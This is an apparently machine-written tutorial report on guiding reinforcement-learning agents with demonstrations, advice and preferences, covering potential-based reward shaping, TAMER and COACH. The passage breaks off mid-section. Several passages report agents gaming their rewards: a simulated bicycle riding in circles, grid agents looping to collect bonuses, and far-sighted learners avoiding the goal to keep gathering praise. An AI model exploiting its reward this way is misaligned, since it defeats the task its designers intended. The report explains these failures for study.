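# Demonstrations, advice and preferences as guidance for reinforcement-learning agents, and the effects of imperfect advisers

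## How an expert can guide a learning agent, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have used it to build strong players of board games and video games, to control robots, and to refine large language models after their initial training. It requires a lot of experience, and an agent that rarely receives a reward learns slowly or not at all. People therefore guide the agent by performing the task for it to copy (a demonstration), telling it what to do or how it is doing (advice), or judging which of two attempts is better (a preference). These forms of guidance require different things from the expert and carry different amounts of information. The effect of an expert's mistakes on the agent depends on whether the agent also has a reward of its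 own to learn from.

### A small grid and a rare reward

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is the top-right corner. The square the agent occupies is its state, and in each state it has four actions: up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. The move that enters the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other move earns 0. These rewards make up the task reward, which defines the task before anyone adds guidance.

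A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. We compare policies by their return, the total reward from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every move of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route of eight moves has a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48, while a route of twenty moves has a return of 0.14. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. If the agent plays optimally afterwards, moving right from the start has a Q-value of 0.48, and moving left has a Q-value of 0.43 because it wastes a move against the wall. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest such value in every state. This grid has many optimal policies, since any mixture of ups and rights that avoids the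 walls reaches the goal in eight moves.

The agent does not have these values at the outset and must estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, starts with a guess for every state and action (say 0) and corrects the guess after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent left, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. As long as every reward and estimate is 0, the term in brackets is also 0. The agent has no basis for preferring one action over another, so it moves at random.

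The chance that eight random moves form a shortest route is 70 in 65,536, or about one in 940. A random walk from corner to corner takes about 107 moves on average. The average rises to about 600 on a ten-by-ten grid and about 3,100 on a twenty-by-twenty grid, where the shortest route is only 38 moves long. The first success raises only the Q-value of the last move, and later updates have to carry the estimate back towards the start one step at a time. A reward like this one, which is zero almost everywhere, is called sparse. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard hard example of this, the agent has to make a long run of correct moves before the score changes.

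### Showing, telling and comparing

A demonstration is a record of an expert performing the task, usually as the states visited and the action taken in each. In the grid, the expert steers right four times and up four times. Advice is anything an adviser tells the agent without performing the task, such as "go right from here", a warning that the wall blocks any move to the left, or a "well done" after a good step. A preference is a judgement that one stretch of behaviour is better than another. The expert watches two recordings of six moves each and picks the one that ends two squares from the goal over the one that ends back at the start.

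Surveys differ in how they separate demonstrations, advice and preferences. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, define advice as teaching signals that a teacher can send "without executing the task", and they count preferences as a form of it. They also note that some older papers include demonstrations in "advice". Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, group demonstrations, critiques and extra rewards as external information, and use "advice" for whatever the outside source supplies. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, treat ordinary demonstrations separately and group feedback, preferences and several other signals as "human guidance". From here on, this report follows Najar and Chetouani in distinguishing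 demonstrations from advice by whether the teacher performs the task, but it treats preferences as a third kind of guidance, because ranking two whole attempts is a different job from giving a tip about the next move. "Adviser" means the person or program that supplies any of the three.

An expert who gives demonstrations must be able to do the task through the agent's body or controls. Giving advice takes less manual skill but more understanding of the agent's situation. Someone who writes general rules in advance has to know what the robot can sense and do, as Najar and Chetouani point out, and someone who gives tips during the task needs time to communicate each one, which a fast task may not allow. To give preferences, the expert only has to recognise a good result. Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of help to that of a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but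 whose comments still improve the athlete. An agent guided by feedback or preferences may therefore end up better than its teacher.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured some of the difference in effort by comparing twelve people who answered preference questions about a robot arm with twelve others who had corrected such an arm by moving it with their hands. On a standard workload questionnaire, the first group rated physical demand at 3.8 and the second at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for the first group and 24.2 for the second, but the groups were too small to establish that difference. Answering preference questions therefore takes less physical effort, but it is less clear whether it takes less mental effort.

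Signals that take less effort to give also carry less information. The eight moves of a demonstration in the grid pick out one sequence among 65,536, which is at most 16 bits. A recommended action is one choice in four, or 2 bits, and a "well done" or a preference is a single bit. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for robots that work alongside people, where yes-or-no ratings are fast and easy to give but training needs more of them.

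How many more examples are needed depends on the task. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal 5 to 15 metres away, with a reward of 10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. With demonstrations to steer its exploration, the robot needed only 50 to 100 labelled examples. It needed 350 to 500 with directional advice such as "more to the left", and almost ten times as many with plain good-or-bad scores as with directional advice. Yet in a simulated game of billiards, directional advice did as well as demonstrations or slightly better. Schiavi and colleagues suspect that the walking task favoured demonstrations because crudely heading for the goal works well there and is easy to copy. In both comparisons, programs gave the guidance in place of human trainers,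 so the counts don't reflect human mistakes.

The number of bits in a signal is also a poor guide to what information it contains. The demonstrated route shows what to do on the eight squares before the goal, but not on the sixteen squares off the route, and it doesn't rank one bad route against another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how far each kind of guidance narrows down the rewards the teacher might have in mind. In a small grid, demonstrations narrowed them most when there were five examples of each kind. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two routes, while a demonstration only ranks the shown route above alternatives from the same starting point. The analysis assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes.

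### Where guidance enters the learner

The same advice can have quite different effects depending on which part of the agent it changes. For example, the designer could turn "go right from the start" into a shaping reward, a small extra reward that the agent receives whenever it goes right from the starting square. The agent's learning rule treats this exactly like reward from the environment, so its influence spreads backwards to every earlier move that leads to that square.

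Advice can also act on the agent's value estimates. Najar and Chetouani describe a family of methods by Knox and Stone that fit a model Ĥ to a person's past praise and blame, then add it to the agent's own estimate, as Q + βĤ, with a weight β that shrinks over time. These methods don't add praise to the reward because praise already judges an action together with its consequences, whereas a reward is one term in a longer sum. If the agent adds up future praise as though it were reward, it counts those consequences again. Knox and Stone found that human feedback worked better when the agent did not look ahead to future feedback.

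A less intrusive approach is to change only the agent's choice of action, leaving the rewards and estimates alone. The agent can use Q + βĤ to pick a move but store the unaltered Q. It can follow the advice for a while and learn from what happens. Or it can multiply the action probabilities from its own experience by those from the advice, which is a form of policy shaping. If experience favours up over right by nine to one and the adviser favours right by four to one, the product favours up by nine to four, so enough experience outweighs the advice.

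Guidance can also enter through stored experience. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a memory of past moves and their results. The agent need not have chosen those moves itself, so a designer can add demonstrations to the buffer. Schiavi and colleagues let a model of the trainer's advice adjust the agent's actions in every second episode, stored the results with the agent's other experience, and withdrew the help after a set number of episodes. Experience stored this way accurately records how the environment responded, even when the advice was poor.

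Last, the expert can choose the starting states. Bignold and colleagues describe training in which the agent starts close to the goal, then farther away as it improves. An agent that starts next to the goal in the grid has a one-in-four chance of reaching it on its first random move.

### Helping with a reward, or defining one

The discussion so far assumes that the agent still receives a reward of 1 at the goal. In that case, an adviser who wrongly says "go left" wastes some of the agent's time. The agent bumps into the wall and collects no reward, so its estimate for that move stays low. Later experience can correct the advice because the adviser does not control the reward.

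When the environment provides no reward, the agent must construct one from what the expert shows, says or prefers. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward under which the demonstrated actions are the best choices. TAMER, an early method by Knox and Stone, estimates the trainer's reward from good-or-bad signals. Methods that learn from preferences fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, so that the attempts people preferred score higher. They then train the agent on those scores. If the constructed reward is mistaken, the agent cannot discover this by trial and error, because it has no other measure of success.

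The same kind of guidance can play different roles. A demonstration can be stored in the replay buffer and used alongside a task reward, or it can be used to learn a reward. Praise can be a bonus added to the task reward or the agent's whole objective. The effect of an adviser's errors depends on which role the guidance plays.

The first job has a clear safety test called policy invariance, which guidance passes if it leaves the set of optimal policies for the task reward unchanged. Even well-meant guidance can easily fail this test. Suppose an adviser grants a bonus of 0.2 each time the agent enters the central square, because it is halfway to the goal. From the centre, walking on to the goal has a return of 0.9³, or 0.73, while stepping out and back in forever has a return of 0.18 / (1 − 0.81), or 0.95. The best policy under the combined reward therefore never reaches the goal. In 1999,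 Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward cannot cause this problem if it is built from differences in a potential function, which scores how promising each state is.

Policy invariance means that advice does not change which policies are optimal, but an agent may still fail to find them. For example, an agent that always obeys the advice "go left" stays against the wall, even though the optimal policies are unchanged. Methods that apply advice to the agent's choice of action therefore need some way to reduce the advice's influence over time.

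The invariance test cannot be applied to guidance that defines the reward, because there is no earlier set of best policies to compare with the new one. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes between adding to a task reward, replacing it, and guiding the agent without changing it. He holds that invariance is undefined for a replacement unless an explicit construction ties it to the original task. Experimenters often hide a true reward from the agent and score the result against it. This is a sensible check, but it measures how accurately the agent recovered the reward, and no such hidden reward is available outside the laboratory.

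### Three ways for an adviser to fall short

Collecting more answers can compensate for an adviser's random errors. If an adviser picks the better of two routes 80% of the time and its errors are independent of one another, the majority of five answers is wrong 6% of the time, and the majority of twenty-five is wrong 0.04% of the time. How much extra data is needed depends on the kind of guidance. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) added random errors to simulated feedback for two walking robots. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons then matched the true reward less closely. Those learned from demonstrations, which had matched it less closely to begin with, changed less. They warn that real people may have biases that this kind of noise does not imitate.

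A systematic bias pushes every answer in the same direction. If the adviser wrongly believes the goal is in the top-left corner, twenty-five answers will all be wrong, and their agreement will give the agent more reason to trust them. Merker and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee attends to the laptop on the table but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human. More demonstrations from the same person repeat the omission, and if the robot has no other reward, the omission becomes part of its goal. They propose looking for features that vary suspiciously in the demonstrations and asking the person about them. In their study of twelve users, both these targeted questions and an explanation of what to attend to brought the learned reward closer to the intended one.

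Bias can also come from how the agent interprets guidance. Najar and Chetouani report experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people who could only praise or punish past actions also used the signal to guide future ones. The agent interpreted this encouragement as feedback on what it had just done. Learning improved markedly once the teachers had a separate channel for suggestions.

Honest uncertainty is different from both kinds of error. An adviser who says "probably right, I'm 60% sure", and whose tips of that sort prove correct about six times in ten, has made no mistake. The agent should favour the tip at odds of three to two and keep exploring. Uncertainty does harm when it isn't passed on to the agent. Metz and colleagues define a comparison so that the answer can be "equal" as well as "first" or "second". If an interface offers only two buttons, an expert who can't tell has to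 guess, and the agent treats the guess as a judgement.

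## The simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The standard example of a bonus that changed the task comes from a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) required an agent to stay upright while riding to a particular place. Lagoudakis and Parr later used the same simulator in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, where they put the goal a kilometre away and started the bicycle at a right angle to it. The agent observes the angle of the handlebars, the lean of the bicycle, and how fast both are changing. At each step it picks one of three torques for the handlebars and one of three positions for the rider's weight, for a total of nine actions.

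Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), which is closely related to Q-learning but corrects each estimate towards the value of the action the agent takes next, rather than the value of the best action. The parameter λ sets how far each correction spreads back over earlier moves. This learner needs little help with balance alone, because a bad rider falls within seconds and every fall is informative. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up on the balancing task, Randløv gave a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The agent had to stay up for 1,000 seconds, long enough to cover 2.8 kilometres.

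Reaching the goal is much rarer. At that speed a direct ride takes about six minutes, and the simulator Lagoudakis and Parr describe advances a hundredth of a second per step. The discount factor Randløv used for balancing, 0.99 per step, would shrink a reward only one minute away by a factor of about 10²⁶. The agent therefore needs some signal along the way, and Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal.

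The agent then rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their explanation that they had rewarded driving towards the goal without punishing driving away from it. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap, then moves the same distance away without penalty during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, 17 laps bring as much reward as riding directly to the goal, and the agent can get more by continuing to circle.

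The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for moving away from the goal. Lagoudakis and Parr did this with a shaping reward of 1% of the net change in distance to the goal, in metres, so the rewards over a full circle sum to zero. With their own learning method and 5,000 short training episodes, the agent reached the goal about 95% of the time, usually after riding little more than a kilometre. Removing the incentive to circle was not enough for Q-learning, which never reached the goal with the same reward in their tests.

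Randløv's learner eventually reached the goal, but according to *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2004), Randløv had to give it shaping rewards and add the acceleration of the lean to the state. It then took 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. It still tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 kilometres to get 1 kilometre away. Yet good policies are not rare: when Martin drew policies at random from a simple family, about one in 180 reached the goal on all thirty attempts, and more than half of those took a route within 1% of the shortest.

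### The trap in numbers

A few squares are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the agent stands one step from a goal worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and every step closer earns a bonus of 3. Walking into the goal earns 10 + 3 = 13 and ends the episode. The agent can also step back, which costs nothing, and then step forward again for a bonus of 3. Doing this forever earns

0.9 × 3 + 0.9³ × 3 + 0.9⁵ × 3 + … = 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 14.2

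The best policy under the combined reward never finishes.

A slightly smaller bonus of 2.6 would have been safe, because finishing would earn 12.6 and the loop only 12.3. But the safe size depends on the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values future rewards. If it rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the same bonus makes the loop worth about 129. A designer who tunes the bonus by hand has to check it again whenever the goal, the discount factor or the layout changes, and in a large task nobody can list all the loops.

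### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this trap at any size. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s). For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives, on top of the task reward,

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong, and wherever they come from. Later researchers have learned potentials from advice, let them depend on the action as well as the state, and had language models write them.

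The proof of this direction takes only a few lines. Follow the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Both times its weight is γ, so the two terms cancel. The same happens for every state in the middle of the path. After T moves, only the two ends remain:

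γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has a potential of zero, or if the path goes on forever and the discount shrinks the first term to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. This holds even if the environment is random, because the total is the same on every path from s₀.

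Klassen's slides also make the argument in terms of Q-values. With the bonus, the Q-value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The Q-values of any policy shift in this way, so the theorem also covers policies that are good but not optimal. A policy whose return is 0.5 below the best without the bonus is still exactly 0.5 below the best with it.

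In the small example, let the potential be −3 times the distance to the goal, which makes it 0 at the goal, −3 one step away and −6 two steps away. Finishing from one step away earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 3 = 13, as before. Stepping back now costs something, since it earns 0.9 × (−6) + 3 = −2.4. Stepping forward again earns 0.9 × (−3) + 6 = 3.3. The endless loop is worth

(−2.4 + 0.9 × 3.3) / (1 − 0.81) = 3

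Finishing scores 10 more than the other plan, which is exactly the task reward. The bonus adds 3 to both plans, so it can't affect which one is better.

The theorem has a converse. Ng and colleagues showed that for any bonus outside this form, somebody could construct a task in which the bonus makes a worse policy optimal. Without knowing more about the task, a designer therefore can't be sure that such a bonus is safe. It may still be harmless in a particular task, as the flat bonus of 2.6 was at a discount factor of 0.9. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, but that gives the agent no new information.

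A simplified version of the argument covers deterministic tasks in which every episode ends. Suppose that, from every state s, all routes to the end collect the same total discounted bonus, −Φ(s). A route that first moves to s′ must also give this total, so F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) = −Φ(s), which rearranges to the theorem's formula. If a bonus does not fit the formula, two routes from some state must collect different amounts. A task's own reward could favour the route with the smaller bonus by less than that difference, and the bonus would then reverse the choice. A designer who doesn't know the task reward can't rule this out.

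In 2003 Wiewiora proved that shaping with the potential Φ is equivalent to leaving the reward unchanged and starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. The Q-learning agent in the five-by-five grid began with an estimate of 0 for every action, and a good potential replaces those zeros with better guesses. Experience corrects the initial estimates, so a bad potential slows learning but doesn't change which policies are best.

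Ng and colleagues pointed out that the ideal guess is the optimal value of each state. In the five-by-five grid, that value is 0.478 at the start and 0.531 one square to the right. Moving right from the start then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.531 − 0.478, which is 0, while bumping into the left wall earns 0.9 × 0.478 − 0.478, about −0.05. The agent can therefore tell good moves from bad ones without looking ahead. A designer who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so in practice the potential is an approximation. In the original grid experiments, each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as a rough estimate of the value. Agents with this potential learned faster than those without one, and so did agents that received only half of it.

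### How an episode ends

The potential of the last state does not cancel, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer in the small example subtracts 20 from every potential, including that of the goal. Looping forever now earns 23, because the start has a potential of −23. Finishing earns only 10 + 0.9 × (−20) + 23 = 15, so the agent does better by looping, even though every bonus follows the formula. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero, whatever potentials the other states have. Finishing then earns 33 and looping 23, which restores the gap of 10. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to Grześ, who published it in 2017, along with a similar condition for episodes of fixed length.

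A time limit needs different treatment, because the agent has run out of time in an ordinary state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential there and calculate the resulting error. Their episodes last at most 324 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so the leftover term shrinks to about 4% of the final potential. The comparison between two policies can shift by at most twice that. The error would be more serious with a short time limit or a very large potential.

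### The same best policy, reached or not

Policy invariance doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches an optimal policy, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much this matters in two navigation tasks on a nine-by-nine grid. In one, a wall with a single opening separates the start from the goal. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent sees only a small window of squares around itself and receives a task reward only at the goal, between 0.1 and 1 depending on how quickly it arrives. They trained the agent with PPO, a widely used method that directly adjusts a neural network's action probabilities. They did 160 training runs of three million steps each, with ten runs for every combination of task, window size and bonus they tried.

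They compared two potentials, both scaled to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other uses the length of the shortest open path. As a control, they tried a one-way bonus that, like the bicycle's reward, rewards the agent for getting closer in a straight line but gives no penalty for moving away. The results for the lava task with a seven-by-seven window were as follows.

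| Extra reward | Average success rate during training | Success rate at the end | Training episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 28.9% |
| One-way bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.7% |

None of the twenty runs with the one-way bonus learned either task. The trained agents moved in loops in nearly every episode, and an episode that ran out of time collected a total bonus of about 11, compared with 2 to 2.5 with the proper potential. They died less often than the others only because they hardly went anywhere. Since the straight-line potential uses the same distances, the difference comes entirely from whether retreat is penalized.

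The shortest-path potential helped with the lava. Without a bonus, the agent failed mainly because it couldn't find the opening, and this potential leads it straight there. Its advantage over no bonus was borderline with the seven-by-seven window (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the five-by-five one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which often points at the lava, gave no detectable benefit, and on the wall task with the smaller window it slowed learning. The theorem applies equally to all these potentials, but the useful one required the most knowledge, because Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed it from a full map that the agent never saw.

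The early deaths happen because terminal states must have a potential of 0. Lava ends the episode, so its potential is 0, the same as the goal's. An agent halfway to the goal has a potential of about −0.5, so stepping into the lava earns an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonuses add up to the same total either way, so dying is never the better plan, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet. In a simulation the extra deaths waste some time, but on a real robot, more than twice as many accidents at the start of training would be a strong reason to choose another potential.

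The discount factor in the formula causes another side effect. In the small example, an agent that bumps into a wall two steps from the goal receives a bonus of 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = 0.6 for going nowhere, and it would receive more for going nowhere farther away. These bonuses cancel over an entire path, but many learners estimate values from short stretches, where the bonuses can mislead them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this effect when three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the wall task with the smaller window, although all ten runs without a bonus did. They then added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the bonus for staying in place into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the cause is something else, which they do not identify.

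In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues ran a comparison on a much harder problem, teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed. They began with basic rewards for following the command smoothly, then added three common extras for keeping the torso upright, holding the body at a height of 0.6 metres and keeping the legs symmetrical. In one version the robot earned the extras directly, at every moment it held a good posture, while in the other it earned them as differences in potential, for improving its posture. They trained the robot ten times with each version and ten times with the basic rewards alone.

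The potentials barely sped up learning, but they made the results more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for the direct extras and 2.0 for the basic rewards alone. They also made the rewards easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each extra from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potential version changed little. With heavy direct extras, the robot sacrificed running for posture. Rewarding it for staying upright did the most harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the robot with direct extras ran at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the bonus's target, while the one with potentials ran at 0.639.

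Their formula differed slightly from the one in the theorem. Discounting inside the bonus made training unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus and applied the discount factor of 0.99 only in the learner. They acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance, but the departure is small. Their bonus equals the exact one plus 0.01 × Φ(s′), so it also rewards the potential directly, at one-hundredth of its strength. Lagoudakis and Parr's bicycle reward has the same form. In their case the extra term is a penalty that grows with the distance from the goal, so it can only encourage the agent to hurry.

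With the basic rewards alone, the humanoid robot ran with its legs turned inward, which probably kept it from falling early in training but hurt it in fast turns. Both kinds of extra reward corrected this. If all the runs had reached the best policy for the basic rewards, an exact potential could not have improved the gait. The guidance mattered here because finite training may stop far from the best policy, and some of the policies it can reach are much better than others.

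### Trainers who praise progress

The bicycle's problem also arises when people reward an agent by hand instead of writing a formula. In the mid-2000s Thomaz and Breazeal asked volunteers to train Sophie, a simulated character who had to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. The volunteers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and they gave noticeably more positive reward than negative. Thomaz and Breazeal suggested that people treat the agent as a pupil who needs encouragement, and some of the praise was meant to encourage Sophie's next move.

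Knox and Stone saw the same habit while developing TAMER. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each of the trainer's signals over the agent's last few actions before fitting its model of the trainer's judgement. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted rating and ignores any praise it expects later, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0.

An agent that adds up future praise can fail to reach the goal even when the trainer's feedback is sensible. This can happen if the trainer praises more strongly than she punishes and the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away, and there is no other reward. From one step away, finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping away and back forever earns (−0.5 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.81), or about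 2.1, so the agent never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.7, the loop earns only about 0.4, so the agent finishes. It also finishes if the trainer punishes as strongly as she praises, because the loop then has a negative value.

In 2012 Knox and Stone tested this by having people train agents to reach a goal in a simple grid, with discount factors across the full range. The agents that gave little weight to the future did best. The far-sighted ones tended to avoid the goal, which Knox and Stone traced to "positive circuits", loops along which the trainer's rewards add up to more than zero. Nearly all earlier researchers who had trained agents with human reward had used short-sighted learners, perhaps because those were the ones that worked.

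A short-sighted agent needs feedback on almost every move and learns little about what the trainer ultimately wants. A year later, Knox and Stone tried removing the task's ending instead. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start and carried on, so finishing no longer stopped the praise. Far-sighted agents then learned the task well, and they also learned more about the goal itself. This worked as long as the agent updated its estimates for all states evenly. When it mostly updated states close to where it was, as it would have to in a large task, the surplus of praise caused problems again.

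The theorem of Ng and colleagues can't fix this by itself, because the agents in these experiments had no task reward besides the trainer's judgement. Adding praise to a task reward is risky under the theorem, because ordinary praise does not have the form of a difference in potential. Employing more trainers doesn't help either, because most of them also tend to be encouraging.

### Judging the agent against its own standard

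TAMER's model assumes that a given action in a given state should receive the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), in which participants gave feedback to a virtual dog as it moved around a grid. The dog's behaviour improved for one group, worsened for another and stayed the same for a third, and then all three groups saw the same final behaviour. Those who had watched the dog improve judged this final behaviour more favourably than those who had watched it decline. People evidently compare an action with what they expect from the agent based on its earlier behaviour.

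This is a problem for a learner that treats each verdict as a fixed fact about the action. Suppose an action leads to a return of 5, while a beginner's usual choice in that state leads to 3. The trainer praises the action. Later the agent usually achieves 6, and the trainer disapproves of the same action. A model fitted to both verdicts ends up somewhere in between. The learner may also lose a good habit when the trainer gets used to it and stops giving praise.

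Such verdicts match the advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state. In the example, the advantage is +2 at first and −1 later. MacGlashan and colleagues built their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic learner, as Najar and Chetouani describe it, one component chooses actions and another computes whether each result was better or worse than expected. A better result makes the action more likely, and a worse one makes it less likely. COACH replaces this computed signal with the human's feedback. If the trainer gives no feedback on a move, the probabilities don't change, so the trainer can stop giving feedback once the agent has mastered a skill. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum if the feedback follows the advantage, and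 they used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

COACH is also less exposed to excessive praise. It never adds up future feedback, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the goal in order to keep collecting praise. If a trainer adds the same amount of praise to all feedback, the effect cancels on average. Each action gets an extra push in proportion to how often the agent chooses it, and these pushes balance out because the probabilities must add up to one. The extra praise still adds noise, which slows learning. If the praise favours particular actions, it does not cancel, and the agent learns the trainer's bias.

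Accurate verdicts of this kind are more closely connected to the theorem about potentials. The advantage equals the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the task reward and V is the value of each state under the agent's current policy. This is the task reward plus a shaping reward with V as the potential. So if a trainer could judge every action accurately against one fixed standard of performance, even a far-sighted agent could add up her verdicts and its best policies would still be those of the original task. But actual trainers revise their standard as the agent improves, and they judge too generously.

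## An adviser who points away from the goal in a four-square grid

The theorem about potentials covers only advice given as a score for each state, and people rarely think that way. A trainer says "go right", or rewards a move she likes. Since 2003, several researchers have tried to let agents use any advice, however bad, without changing which policies are best.

Their methods build on a result for Q-learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that giving an agent the shaping bonus is equivalent to using the potentials as its starting estimates. Suppose one agent receives the bonus and starts with estimates of 0, while another receives no bonus and starts with the potentials as its estimates. Both move from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 3, with no task reward, a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size α of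 0.5. The first agent gets a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 and raises its estimate from 0 to 0.35. The second gets no bonus, but the next state's discounted estimate of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 exceeds its current estimate of 2 by the same 0.7, so it also raises its estimate by 0.35, from 2 to 2.35.

Wiewiora proved by induction that the two agents make identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, because the usual selection rules depend only on the differences between the actions' values.

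Wiewiora concluded that in a small task the designer might as well set the starting values instead of changing the reward. The equivalence also reveals a risk, because an agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. If the values are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because each move the agent tries loses value, which makes untried moves look better. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where one update changes the estimates for many states.

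### Potentials for actions

A potential over states can't express "go right from here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well. The bonus becomes

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum still cancels along the path, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. The agent has to allow for this by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

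Suppose going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.8, and the adviser favours right by giving it a potential of 0.5, against 0 for left. Before the agent has learned anything, its estimates are both 0, so adding the potentials gives 0.5 for right and 0 for left, and it tries right first. With experience, its estimates approach 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for right and 0.8 for left. Adding the potentials back gives the correct 0.9 and 0.8. An agent that didn't add them back would go left, even though the adviser had correctly recommended right. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of advice to continuous actions, such as the force applied by a motor.

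The scheme is still awkward for the adviser. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) give the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action, so she sets its potential to 1 and leaves all the others at 0. Ignoring the discount, the bonus for taking that action is then 0 − 1 = −1. To produce a bonus of +1, she would also have to choose suitable potentials for whatever follows, which requires knowing how the environment works.

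### Turning any reward into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to state the bonus directly and the agent to find the potentials. In their method, dynamic potential-based advice, the adviser attaches a reward R†(s, a) to any action in any state. The agent keeps a second table of values, Φ, which starts at 0. It updates this table after every move in the same way as its Q-values, but using the adviser's reward with the sign reversed:

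Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

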